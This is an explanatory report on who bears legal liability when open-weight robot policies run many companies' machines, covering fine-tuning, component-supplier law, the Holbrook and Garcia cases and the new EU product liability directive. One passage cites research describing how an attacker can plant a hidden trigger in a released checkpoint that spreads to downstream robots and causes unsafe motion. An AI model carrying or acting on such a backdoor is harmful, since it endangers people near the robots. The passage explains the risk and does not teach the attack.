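# Who is responsible when one open AI model runs many companies' robots

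## How one robot model comes to run many companies' machines

A robot policy is a trained model that turns camera images, joint readings and an instruction, such as "put the box on the belt", into robot movements. Some developers publish a policy's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone may download, run and alter them. Such a policy is called open-weight, even if its training data and code stay private. The same weights can then run machines that dozens of unrelated companies design, build and operate.

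Each of those machines involves several businesses. The model developer trains the policy and releases its weights. The robot maker installs the policy in a robot and sells the robot under its own name. The deployer operates the robot, for example in a warehouse or a hospital. When the robot injures someone, product liability law, the EU AI Act and the developer's software licence each divide responsibility among these businesses differently, and each division changes what they spend on safety.

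The technique is recent. In July 2023 Google announced RT-2, a language-and-image model that it had trained to generate robot actions directly. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) compares the announcement with the arrival of GPT-3 in language. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that most of the roughly five million industrial robots in use still repeat a single job, and that the more versatile machines remain unreliable. Even so, shipments of humanoid robots are rising, from about 2,500 in 2024 to a projected total of around 82,000 in 2026. Most firms in this market concentrate on either software or hardware, and only a few attempt both.

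### Open robot models in late 2026

The American robotics start-up Physical Intelligence publishes three policies, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, in a public repository called *openpi*. The company trained the base versions on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. It built π0 to control single arms, pairs of arms and mobile robots, and released it so that others could adapt it to their own robots.

Physical Intelligence offers its newest work through a hosted service instead, which it opened in October 2026 (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Customers upload recordings, fine-tune a model on the developer's computers, and connect their robots to it over the internet. One partner, Actor, runs a driverless wheel loader that fills dump trucks at a commercial site in Utah. The weights of a hosted model never leave the developer, which matters a good deal for liability.

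The chip company NVIDIA publishes a second family of robot models, Isaac GR00T. In April 2026 it released GR00T N1.7 in early access, under a licence that permits commercial use, after validating it on Unitree's G1 humanoid, AGIBot's Genie 1 and a two-armed manipulator named YAM (NVIDIA, 2026). It released the successor, GR00T 2, on 9 November. *Practice Makes Precise*, a post on NVIDIA's blog, reported that Foxconn is applying GR00T 2 to server manufacturing, Nexuni is testing it for laundry handling and Siemens is evaluating it for industrial use (Docca, 2026). *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article for the Chinese outlet Huxiu, said that NVIDIA planned to publish the model's weights and code in December (易, 2026). On 1 December NVIDIA listed GR00T 2 among its open models.

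### From training data to a moving arm

Training starts with recordings that pair camera images, joint positions and an instruction with the movement that followed. The developer adjusts the weights until the policy's output comes close to the recorded movement. Robot recordings are expensive because a person usually has to steer the machine by remote control, so developers now add video of people working with their hands. NVIDIA used 20,854 hours of first-person human video for N1.7. According to 易, it used about 403,000 hours for GR00T 2, along with 10,000 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of recordings from remote-controlled robots.

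N1.7 has three billion weights in two main blocks. The first, a model for images and language, turns the pictures and the instruction into a coarse plan. The second combines that plan with the current joint readings to produce a short sequence of motor commands. Every robot uses both blocks. According to NVIDIA's description of the model, each type of robot also has its own layers for encoding and decoding movements, and an identification number supplied with the images selects the right layers.

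At this stage only the developer can see the whole process. It can search the recordings for bad examples, retrain the policy and test it on the robots in its own laboratory, but it cannot test the policy on a robot that another company has not yet designed.

A developer releases a model by uploading its files. A downloader receives the weights, usually some code, and a model card, which is a short document on the model's training, tests and limits. The downloader may run the policy as often as it likes and change any number in the file, but nobody can tell how the policy will behave by reading three billion numbers, so testing it means running it on a robot and watching. A release may also omit parts of the model. LeRobot's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)*, a repackaged copy from an open-source robotics project, lacks the original's components for predicting subtasks and for reinforcement learning because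 the original developer never released them.

Developers openly promise little about the models they release. In *Safety & Security*, a sheet for the earlier version N1.6, NVIDIA states that it neither tested nor intended the model for critical uses that need functional safety, meaning protective functions that must respond correctly when something goes wrong. Adding guardrails is the user's job. How far licences and disclaimers of this kind protect a developer in court varies.

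The next step is fine-tuning, which means training the released policy further on new data, usually from one body. For NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.7-ApplePnP-V1* (2026), operators wearing a headset steered a Unitree G1 through 402 demonstrations of picking up an apple and setting it down, and the company fine-tuned N1.7 on the recordings. Physical Intelligence found that one to 20 hours of data was enough to fine-tune π0 for a range of tasks. GR00T 2 needs far less data. Docca reports an average success rate of 71 per cent across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each and 95 per cent after five, and 易 puts the data required at under three minutes, though a new body first needs some general movement data.

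A very small company can therefore do this work, possibly without much of a safety department. The percentages measure how many tasks were finished, not how the failures ended, and dropping an apple is very different for liability from hitting a colleague. The robot maker is best placed to find out what happened in the failures, because it holds the new recordings and can run the released and fine-tuned policies side by side on the same machine. The developer doesn't see the recordings or the test results unless the robot maker shares them.

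Integration connects the policy to the motors. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on robots of this kind, divides this path into modules. A control module converts the policy's output into motions that the joints can physically perform, and an execution module then drives the hardware. The robot maker can also build in protections that do not depend on the policy, such as a limit on the arm's speed, a force limiter that stops the arm when the force of a contact passes a threshold, and an emergency stop that lets a bystander halt the machine at once.

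These protections matter because policies make mistakes at a steady rate. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 per cent of the time goes wrong 100 times a day. A good force limiter can reduce many of those errors to nuisances.

Reaction time also depends on the robot's computer. By NVIDIA's timings, with one camera and optimised software, N1.7 takes about 217 milliseconds to produce its next commands on the company's Orin robot computer and about 94 milliseconds on its Thor. An arm moving at one metre per second travels about 22 centimetres in the first interval and 9 in the second. A cheaper robot running the same weights can therefore be slower to react to a person, and the model developer has no say in which computer the robot maker buys.

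Only the robot maker can test the policy, limiter and motors together before the sale. NVIDIA asks for such testing, using data from the intended use and covering the whole system as well as its parts. Simulation helps, but Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) note in *Embodied AI*, a paper on public policy for physical AI systems, that it remains difficult to get models trained in simulation to behave as intended in the real world.

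Once the robot is in use, the deployer decides where it stands, who may walk past it and which adjustable settings to change. Only the deployer sees the daily near misses, and it can run trials on its own floor or switch the machine off. It seldom has the staff to retrain a policy, and the robot maker may not give it access to the weights.

When a new version of the model comes out, a robot maker that wants to use it has to repeat its fine-tuning and tests, because its earlier fine-tuning changed the old version's weights. This applies even to N1.7, which NVIDIA describes as a drop-in replacement for N1.6, with existing robot configurations carrying over. A company whose product works tolerably may well decide not to update.

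### One flaw in many bodies, and no recall

Everyone who fine-tunes a released robot model starts from the same weights (the numbers the model learned in training), so a mistake in those weights can surface in otherwise unrelated products. In May 2026, the Hugging Face page for NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.5-3B*, an older GR00T model, listed 41 fine-tuned versions and 13 adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model). Gong and colleagues describe how an attacker can plant a hidden trigger in a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), and how that trigger can pass to downstream components and lead to unsafe physical behaviour.

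Their example concerns sabotage. Extending it to honest mistakes is an inference, though the evidence on skills supports it. 易 reports that a YAM arm running GR00T 2 assembled a toy truck in 60 per cent of attempts, using only demonstrations that people recorded with a hand-held gripper. If a skill can pass from one body to another through shared weights, faulty behaviour presumably can too. It need not appear on every robot, because fine-tuning may remove it on one, the body-specific layers may mask it on another, and a strong force limiter may keep anyone from noticing it on a third. A robot maker that finds no fault on its own machine has therefore learned little about the released weights. Collecting reports from several makers would provide much more information.

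The other feature is that faulty copies of an open policy are hard to recall. A car manufacturer can trace its vehicles and call them in. The developer of an open policy can delete the file from its own page, publish a warning and release a corrected version, but it cannot reach the copies on other people's computers, which run without any connection to it. Third parties may also keep distributing copies, as LeRobot does with π0.5, and a download count does not identify the users. NVIDIA's open model licence allows it to update the terms to meet legal requirements, and users must then accept the new terms or stop using the model. Someone would still have to find those users, and their robots can keep running in the meantime.

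By contrast, Physical Intelligence can quickly change the models behind its hosted service, so a correction could reach every connected robot without each owner having to act. A faulty update would spread just as easily. Some early customers also had trouble with their network connections. Developers who release open weights give up this control, and so lose the most direct way to prevent an accident from happening again.

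### One accident with four possible causes

Suppose a developer releases a policy for free. A small robot maker downloads it, fine-tunes it for a two-armed robot that lifts boxes from pallets, and sells the robot to a warehouse. A visitor, who has no contract with any of the three companies, walks up to a pallet while the robot is working, and one of the robot's arms strikes the visitor. Medical costs, lost earnings and compensation for pain come to 400,000 euros.

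The accident has four versions. They look identical on the security camera.

| Version | What went wrong | What later tests would show |
|---|---|---|
| Released weights | The policy, as released, fails to slow down when a person comes within the arms' reach. | Other makers' robots with the same weights make the same mistake. |
| Fine-tuning | The released policy did slow down for people. The robot maker recorded all its demonstrations in an empty aisle, and training on them erased that behaviour. | On the same robot, the released policy passes and the fine-tuned one fails. |
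| Force limiter | The policy makes an occasional wrong movement, within the error rate its developer published. The body's force limiter is too weak to stop the arm on contact. | The arm hits too hard whichever policy controls it. |
| Speed limit | Policy and limiter work as specified. The warehouse raised the speed limit above the robot maker's setting in order to move more boxes. | At the original setting, the same contact causes no injury. |

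In every version, the policy issued the command that moved the arm, so the developer is always involved. The visitor never holds any of the evidence. Other robot makers, who may be competitors, hold some of the evidence for the released-weights version. The robot maker has the fine-tuning recordings, and the warehouse has the record of who changed the speed.

Real accidents will often combine several of the four causes. For example, the energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed, so if a warehouse doubles the speed, the limiter must absorb four times the energy, and a limiter that was just adequate becomes too weak. Separating the four causes is artificial, but it shows which party would be responsible under each legal rule.

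### Who owes what to whom

Perlo and colleagues argue that harm from highly autonomous machines calls for new frameworks of accountability and liability. The existing rules are based on a few older concepts that already apply to robots.

Negligence is liability for carelessness. The injured person must generally show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonably careful person or company would have, and thereby caused the harm. In the speed-limit version, the visitor can point to a particular decision by the warehouse. Negligence is much harder to show in the released-weights version, because the visitor must show what a careful developer would have tested for, and practice in the field is still forming.

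Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. In product liability, the victim usually still has to prove that the product had a defect, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires, though the exact test differs between legal systems. A robot maker may therefore have to pay for harm caused by a defective force limiter even if it tested the limiter carefully.

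More than one company may be liable for the same injury. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole sum from any one of them. The company that pays may then have recourse, a right to recover some or all of the money from the others. Suppose a court awards an injured visitor 400,000 euros and holds both the developer and the robot maker liable, with the developer's share at 60 per cent and the robot maker's at 40 per cent. The visitor can collect the full amount from the robot maker, which can claim 240,000 euros from the developer.

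These rules matter most when a defendant cannot pay its share, because they determine who bears that risk. Suppose the robot maker has only 50,000 euros and no insurance. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, meaning too poor or too lightly insured to pay. Under joint and several liability, the visitor collects 50,000 from the robot maker and the other 350,000 from the developer. The developer can then claim the 110,000 it paid above its own share from the robot maker, but will probably recover little. If each company owes only its own share, the developer pays 240,000, the robot maker pays the 50,000 it has, and the visitor goes without the remaining 110,000.

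A debt to a victim also differs from a duty to a regulator. Safety laws may require a company to assess risks, keep records or report serious incidents, whether or not anyone has been harmed. A public authority enforces these duties, typically by ordering the company to withdraw the product or by imposing fines, which go to the state and not to the visitor. A company can comply with all of these duties and still owe the visitor 400,000 euros. In many legal systems, a breach of a safety rule does help a victim to prove carelessness or a defect. But a law that gives a developer few duties to the regulator does not by itself settle whether the developer must pay for the visitor's injury.

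## American law: when the supplier of a part answers for the whole machine

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so lawsuits over the same kind of robot accident can end differently in Michigan and Florida. But many state courts start from the same text, the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, wrote it as a summary of the case law, and it is not binding until a court adopts it. Section 5 covers companies that supply parts for other companies' products. According to the law firm Morris, Manning & Martin (2014), as many as 30 states have adopted the section or cited it with approval.

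Under section 5, a business that sells or otherwise distributes a component is liable for harm from the finished product if the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm. Even if the component is sound, the business is liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. Otherwise, the supplier is not liable under the section. A California Court of Appeal (2015) noted that in California the same doctrine protects suppliers against negligence claims as well as strict liability claims.

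The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), after an accident on a press line that made parts for microwave ovens. Komatsu supplied the presses, each with a light curtain, an infrared beam that stops the line when something breaks it. Another company, Orii, drew the layout to the factory's specifications. The layout put a robotic unloader in the path of the last beam, so the line could run only with that light curtain off. McArthur Davis, a worker, reached in to remove a piece of scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand. Orii settled, and Komatsu won in the federal trial court, which found nothing wrong with the presses when they left Komatsu.

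The Tennessee judges answered only the general question of state law and left the dispute over Komatsu to the federal courts. They protected suppliers because holding the maker of a sound part liable for every machine containing it would force that maker to hire experts to check designs it had no role in developing.

### How the companies behind one robot line fared

A lawsuit over a fatal accident at a Michigan car-parts factory shows how courts assign responsibility when more companies are involved. Flex-N-Gate, a parts manufacturer, bought robots from FANUC and hired an integrator, Prodomax, to design, build and install an assembly line around them at the factory of an affiliate, Ventra Ionia. Retractable walls divided the line into six zones, and opening a zone's door stopped only the robots in that zone.

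On 7 July 2015 Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, stopped one zone of a production line and then climbed over a lowered wall into the next, which still had power. The sensors there apparently registered an empty fixture by mistake. A robot from a third zone reached in with a new part and crushed her head. Within hours, the line was reprogrammed so that opening any door shut all of it down.

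Her husband sued six companies. One robot manufacturer won judgment before the formal exchange of evidence began because its engineer had visited the site and sworn that none of its machines stood near the accident, as Butler Snow's *It Wasn't Me* (2019) explains. In *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan decided most of what remained after four years.

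| Company | Role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ventra Ionia | Employer | Paid $125,000 in workers' compensation and was not a defendant |
| A robot manufacturer | None of its machines were involved | Won early judgment in 2019 |
| FANUC | Made the robots on the line | Left the case by agreement in June 2021 |
| Flex-N-Gate | Ordered the line and bought the robots | Won judgment, as neither manufacturer nor seller |
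| Prodomax | Designed, built and installed the line | Still faced the product liability claims |

Injured workers sue manufacturers because workers' compensation limits their claims against their employer. It pays without proof of fault, but in Michigan it is the exclusive remedy against an employer, as the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan noted in its 2020 opinion in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*. A visitor to a warehouse isn't an employee, so the visitor can still sue the warehouse.

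No judge ruled on whether FANUC's robots were defective, so its departure from the case is weak evidence about the liability of suppliers of general-purpose machines. Prodomax, the company most like a small robot maker, fared worst. It argued that Holbrook had misused the line in a way it could not have foreseen. The judge replied that Prodomax had foreseen people climbing between zones, because it had installed the walls partly to stop them.

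### Whether a file of weights is a product

The robot in the warehouse is a product by any definition, so its maker cannot avoid product liability by arguing that it isn't one. The model developer might avoid liability with that argument, since it supplied only a file. Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022), a note by a law firm that defends manufacturers, says that courts have largely declined to treat software as a product and that *Holbrook* may be an outlier.

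*Holbrook* concerned the program that told the robots when to move and which zones to stop. Michigan's statute defines a product to include all its component parts. The judge consulted dictionaries from around 1995, when the legislature adopted that wording, and found that one defined "product" to include things produced by "intellectual effort". The robots would not have moved together without the program, so it was an essential part of the line and therefore a product.

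The defendants themselves argued for this result. Michigan's product liability statute caps damages unless the defendant was grossly negligent, and it replaces ordinary negligence claims. A ruling that software is a product can therefore reduce what a victim recovers.

States without such a statute often look to the Restatement's definition of a product. It covers tangible goods, and other things if people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied similar reasoning to a chatbot app. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, so the judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

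A robot policy should pass this test more easily than a chatbot, because it outputs motor commands, and any injury comes from the motion they cause, not from ideas. The developer's better argument is that a file of weights does nothing until someone else builds a robot around it, whereas the program in *Holbrook* came with a finished assembly line and the chatbot came as a finished app. A court that follows Michigan's wording, which treats a part as a product, would probably reject that argument. A court that insists on tangible goods could accept it, and the visitor would then have to prove that the developer was careless.

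### What counts as a defect in a part with no fixed use

American law recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, for instance because a file was corrupted. A mistake from training is present in every copy of a policy, so a plaintiff would most naturally claim a design defect. Under the Restatement, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger. Courts in some states ask instead, or as well, whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect.

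These tests are hard to apply to a part that can go into almost anything. Two older examples mark the limits of liability. Fischer (2002), writing on suppliers of parts and raw materials, cites raw coffee beans contaminated with arsenic. The grower would be liable even though its customer roasts and packs the beans, because the arsenic was already in them when they were supplied. In a 1978 case that the Tennessee judges discussed, a worker fell into an open pit around a furnace. The furnace heated metal as it should, and it was not defective merely because it failed to protect him from a pit his employer had designed.

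A policy that fails to slow down near people partly resembles both. The developer can argue that the policy is meant to produce movements, and that fences, force limiters and the robot maker are supposed to protect people from the arm. The visitor can answer that the pit was outside the furnace, but the dangerous movement comes from the policy itself and recurs in other companies' robots.

The visitor's answer seems the better one if the developer promoted the model for work among people, but it is weaker if the documentation clearly restricts the model to fenced areas. The visitor would also need an alternative design, such as a version that reliably slows down and that the developer could have trained on more recordings with bystanders. An occasional wrong movement is a weaker basis for a claim. If every available policy makes mistakes and the developer has published the rate, a robot maker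 should build its robot to cope with those mistakes.

Section 5 leaves the burden of proof with the injured person. In the talk *Component Suppliers*, Bowbeer (2000), a lawyer for the manufacturer 3M, stresses that the section is "not a defense" but a description of what the claimant must prove. The visitor would therefore have to find out which weights were running and how they behave on other robots. Ian Stewart, a defence litigator writing for the insurance-claims publication CLM, expects such cases to depend on decision logs, sensor data and the exact version of the model in use. He adds that tracing a fault to one supplier may take forensic engineering that didn't exist five years ago. American courts can order companies to hand over such records, but expert fees for interpreting them may use up a large part of a 400,000-euro claim.

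### How much help makes the developer a participant

If the weights are sound, the developer is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating them. Under the official comments to section 5, a supplier participates if, for example, it designs a part specifically for the finished product, helps change the product to fit the part, or plays a substantial role in choosing the right part. Meeting the buyer's specification or giving technical advice about its own part is not enough on its own.

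Courts have ruled in roughly the same way. Bowbeer cites a ruling that General Electric's advice to breast implant manufacturers on how to process its silicone gel did not amount to participating in the implants' design. In a Rhode Island case about a conveyor belt, by contrast, a distributor had selected the parts and guided the contractor who assembled them. The appeals court sent the claim against the distributor back for trial but rejected the claim against the parts' manufacturer.

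No court has drawn up such a list for robot models, but the comments suggest the following.

| What the developer does | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Publishes weights, documentation and general fine-tuning scripts | No participation: it supplies a standard part with instructions |
| Answers a robot maker's questions about the model | No participation: this is advice about the part |
| Trains a version to the robot maker's written specification | Usually no participation, if the robot maker alone decides how to use it |
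| Sends engineers who install the model | Depends on their work: Komatsu's technician installed the presses, but Orii drew the layout |
| Sends engineers who choose the training data or safety settings for that robot | Probably participation |

The developer's participation makes it liable only if its help also contributed to the defect. If its engineers helped to mount the cameras and the arm later struck someone because the force limiter was too weak, their work on the cameras would not make the developer liable.

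Bowbeer argues that liability without participation would encourage suppliers to stay ignorant of how customers use their parts. But under the existing rule, a developer can reduce its exposure to liability by refusing to help a robot maker with safety.

### Google and the Character.AI chatbot

*Garcia* is the closest an American court has come to applying these rules to the developer of an underlying AI model. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app made by Character Technologies. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

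The founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational language model that Google declined to release to the public. They left in 2021 to start Character Technologies. According to the complaint, the model behind the app was invented and first built at Google. From 2023 Google also supplied the company with cloud computing and specialised chips, and the complaint alleged that the app could not have become a product without them. In August 2024 Google licensed the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

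Google asked the judge to dismiss the claims. At that stage a judge assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. In May 2025 the judge let the component claim against Google proceed. If Google had contributed its own intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, it had supplied a part. Google also provided computers the app needed, which supported the allegation that it had participated substantially in integrating that part into the app. The complaint linked the harm to the part by alleging that the language model's human-like manner made the app defective.

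The judge compared Google with a car-seat manufacturer in an earlier Florida case, and Google's alleged role went further than that company's. The company had designed its seats together with the carmaker, but this alone did not count as substantial participation, because most parts have to fit into a larger product.

In a passage especially relevant to open models, the judge said that Google had not supplied a component if the complaint meant only that Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made publicly available. The judge compared this to a failed claim against brand-name drug companies whose package leaflets other manufacturers had copied.

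Google denied the allegations, telling *Law360* that it had not created the app "or any component part of it" (Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the suit, giving them 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). The terms were not public, and the court filings contained no admission of liability (Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026)). The order shows that a claim of this kind can survive an early challenge, but no jury tested the facts.

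Offering a model for anonymous download differs from Google's alleged role in almost every respect the judge emphasised. The developer rents the robot maker no computers, lends it no engineers and may never learn that it exists, so a claim based on participation should fail. Sayidali, in *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, therefore sees the risk mainly for suppliers that help to customise and integrate their models. A hosted service such as Physical Intelligence's, where customers fine-tune on the developer's computers, is closer to the facts alleged in *Garcia*.

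A claim that the weights themselves were defective is harder to dismiss, because a robot maker that downloads a policy installs the developer's own weights in its product. That is much more like fitting a supplier's motor than copying its design. A developer will certainly quote the passage on publicly available technology, but that passage concerned a company that had built something similar for itself, and the drug manufacturers had copied a text.

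On the negligence claim in *Garcia*, the judge found that the defendants owed a duty of care because they had released a product with foreseeable risks that they were in a position to control. The developer of an open policy largely loses that control once others download it, so a visitor would have a stronger claim that the developer tested the policy inadequately before release than that it failed to fix robots afterwards.

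### Warnings, bulk suppliers and sophisticated purchasers

A part can also be defective because its supplier failed to warn of a danger. Two established defences limit that duty to warn. The bulk-supplier defence began with companies that deliver materials such as solvents by the tanker load. They cannot label every product that contains the solvent, so a proper warning to the manufacturer that buys it may be enough. The sophisticated-purchaser defence applies when the buyer knows of the danger, or should know because of its expertise.

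Under a similar rule in the comments to section 5, a supplier need not warn a sophisticated buyer that a part is unsuitable for the buyer's special purpose. Courts have applied such rules strictly, even when the manufacturer cannot pay the injured person. In litigation over jaw implants, Bowbeer reports, the chemical company DuPont escaped liability for its material although the implant manufacturer was insolvent. DuPont would not have been liable even if it had known about the implants and their risks, as long as it had reason to believe the manufacturer knew of those risks too.

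The bulk-supplier defence only partly fits an open model. Like a company that sells solvents in bulk, the developer cannot directly warn the people who will stand near the robots. But it can easily warn the robot maker in the model card, so the defence would be little help to a developer that knew of a specific danger and left it out.

Whether a small robot maker counts as a sophisticated buyer depends on the danger. It surely knows that heavy arms injure people and that learned policies make mistakes, so the developer need not warn it of either. It knows far less about the weights, which it cannot check by reading them, and it may not know which situations were missing from the training recordings. The comments allow for a duty to warn in special circumstances, which Bowbeer describes as a "tremendous imbalance" between what the supplier and the buyer know.

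That exception would help the visitor if the developer had seen the fault in its own tests or other robot makers had reported it, but less if nobody had noticed it. In the warehouse example, the robot maker could also have found the fault by having someone approach the robot under safe conditions. A court could well decide that any company selling robots for use around people should have run that obvious test. The defence is much weaker if the fault appears only in rare lighting or with an unusual instruction, because a small company's tests would probably have missed it. In either case, the defence applies only to the complaint about warnings, and the visitor can still argue that the policy's design was defective.

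### How states divide the damages

Once a jury has found several companies at fault, state law determines how much each must pay. Under full joint and several liability, any one of them can be made to pay the whole sum. Under several liability, each owes only its own share. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of mock jurors, describes a compromise that many states use. A defendant owes only its own share unless its fault reaches a threshold, most commonly 50 or 51 per cent, in which case it may have to pay the whole sum.

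The threshold can matter more than the exact percentages. In the earlier example, a visitor is awarded 400,000 euros against a developer and a robot maker that has only 50,000 euros. Under a 51 per cent threshold, a developer found 60 per cent at fault must pay the remaining 350,000. If the jury assigns the developer 45 per cent instead, it owes only 180,000, so the visitor collects 230,000 in total and loses 170,000. For most injury claims, California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

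Two recent state laws deal with AI directly. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. In the warehouse case, the developer, the robot maker and the warehouse could not defend themselves by saying that the policy acted on its own. They could still dispute causation or foreseeability and blame one another, and the law does not decide which of them is liable.

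Colorado's 2026 law, which replaced the state's earlier AI Act, divides fault between developers and deployers in proportion to each one's responsibility. But Nguyen and colleagues explain that the rule covers only claims under state anti-discrimination law over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. A person struck by a robot arm therefore cannot use it.

Companies can also agree in advance on who will pay, and Nguyen and colleagues expect a model's developer and the company deploying it to do so by contract. *Holbrook* shows that even a negotiated deal can leave this in dispute. Flex-N-Gate had ordered its assembly line for about $3.5 million, on standard terms that required Prodomax to defend it against lawsuits, but Prodomax's quotation had come with different terms. In a later 2021 opinion in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, the judge held that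 a jury would have to decide whether that quotation was a binding offer, and so whether Prodomax owed Flex-N-Gate its legal costs. When a company downloads a model for free, it negotiates nothing, and the only terms are those of the developer's licence.

### The warehouse accident under section 5

Suppose the accident happens in a state that follows section 5, and that the robot maker downloaded the policy without help from the developer.

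If the released weights caused the accident, the robot maker is strictly liable, because the defective part is in its product. The developer is probably liable too, if the court treats the weights as a product and accepts that slowing down near people was one of the policy's functions. Neither point is settled, and the developer may also argue that a free release is not commercial distribution. The warehouse owes nothing unless it ignored earlier near misses.

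If fine-tuning erased the safe behaviour, the robot maker alone is liable, because the policy was sound when the developer released it and publishing a fine-tuning script is not substantial participation. That could change if the developer knew that ordinary fine-tuning tends to erase this behaviour and didn't say so, since a small robot maker might reasonably not have known.

With the weak force limiter, the robot maker is also liable and the developer is not, because the policy's error was within its published rate and the robot should have withstood it. If the robot maker bought the limiter from another company, section 5 applies to that supplier too. That company is liable if the limiter did not perform as rated, but not if it correctly built the weak limiter the robot maker specified.

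If the warehouse raised the speed limit, the visitor has a strong negligence claim against the warehouse and none against the developer. The robot maker may still have to defend itself. By setting a speed limit, it showed that it foresaw someone might want to exceed it, just as Prodomax foresaw that people might climb its walls, and this weakens any argument that the warehouse misused the robot. The visitor would still have to show that the robot was defective because the warehouse could change the setting so easily. A password or a fixed maximum speed would be an obvious alternative design, and a jury that found the robot defective for lacking one would divide the fault between the robot maker and the warehouse.

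## European product liability: model developer and robot maker side by side

Under the European Union's new product liability rules, a person injured by a robot can often claim full compensation from either the robot maker or the model developer. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive, sets out what the 27 member states' product liability laws must contain. National rules may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive, except where it allows this.

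The national laws are due by 9 December 2026. They will cover products that a business first supplies on the EU market after 8 December, while the 1985 rules continue to cover older ones. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day under neither set of rules. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

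A robot and the model that runs it can fall on different sides of that date. If a robot maker starts selling a robot in 2027 with weights released in April 2026, the new rules apply to the robot. The developer could argue that its weights still fall under the old rules, and lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product under those rules. The Directive does not settle whether each download of an unchanged file counts as a new product.

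Many countries are late in writing the new Directive into national law. In the summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany has since passed its law and published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). As of 4 December, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament. A directive does not bind private companies directly, so courts in a country that misses the deadline will keep applying the old national law, interpreting it in line with the new Directive as far as the old law's wording allows.

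### The weights as a component

The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies if the developer in the warehouse example sold its policy to the robot maker instead of giving it away, and both companies first supplied their products after 8 December.

Article 4 counts software as a product. The recitals, explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles, mention AI systems by name and add that it does not matter whether software is stored on a device or runs in the cloud. Information and mere source code are not products, but a developer would have a weak case for excluding a weights file as only a long list of numbers. The Directive covers software because running it can cause damage, and a robot runs the weights to move.

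Even a court that accepted the argument that weights are not a product could hold the developer liable. Article 4 defines a component as any tangible or intangible item integrated into a product or connected with it. The reasoning attached to the German bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirms that the maker of a component can be liable even if the component is not a product in its own right. An American developer might win its case on that argument, but a European developer usually could not.

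A hosted policy is also a component. Under the Directive, it is a related service, meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. An ordinary internet connection is not a related service, but a robot that becomes dangerous when its connection drops may itself be defective.

### Two manufacturers and one debt

Article 8(1) of the Directive makes the robot maker liable if the robot is defective, even if the defect comes from a component that another company made. The developer is also liable if a defect in its policy made the robot defective. The Directive has no counterpart to the American test of substantial participation, so a developer with a sound policy does not become liable under the Directive by advising a robot maker. It therefore has less reason to refuse to answer questions about safety. Careless advice could still lead to a negligence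 claim under national law.

Both companies are liable only if the robot maker integrated the policy itself or consented to someone else doing so, which Article 4 calls the manufacturer's control. The recitals give the example of a television advertised with a video app that the buyer must download from another company's website. The television's manufacturer remains liable if the app is defective. A robot maker that advertises a particular policy for customers to download would be in the same position.

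A robot maker does not consent to other software merely by making it possible to install or by recommending certain brands. If a warehouse buys a robot and loads a policy that the robot maker neither supplied nor approved, the visitor can bring a product liability claim for a defect in that policy only against the developer. In that case, the claim does require the weights to be a product in their own right.

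A manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply software updates, either itself or through another company. A robot maker that sends updates to its robots therefore remains responsible for some defects that arise after the sale.

The visitor need not prove that anyone was careless. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, along with the product's design, presentation and foreseeable use, and the other products likely to be used with it. The visitor does not have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, as many American plaintiffs must. However, the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect.

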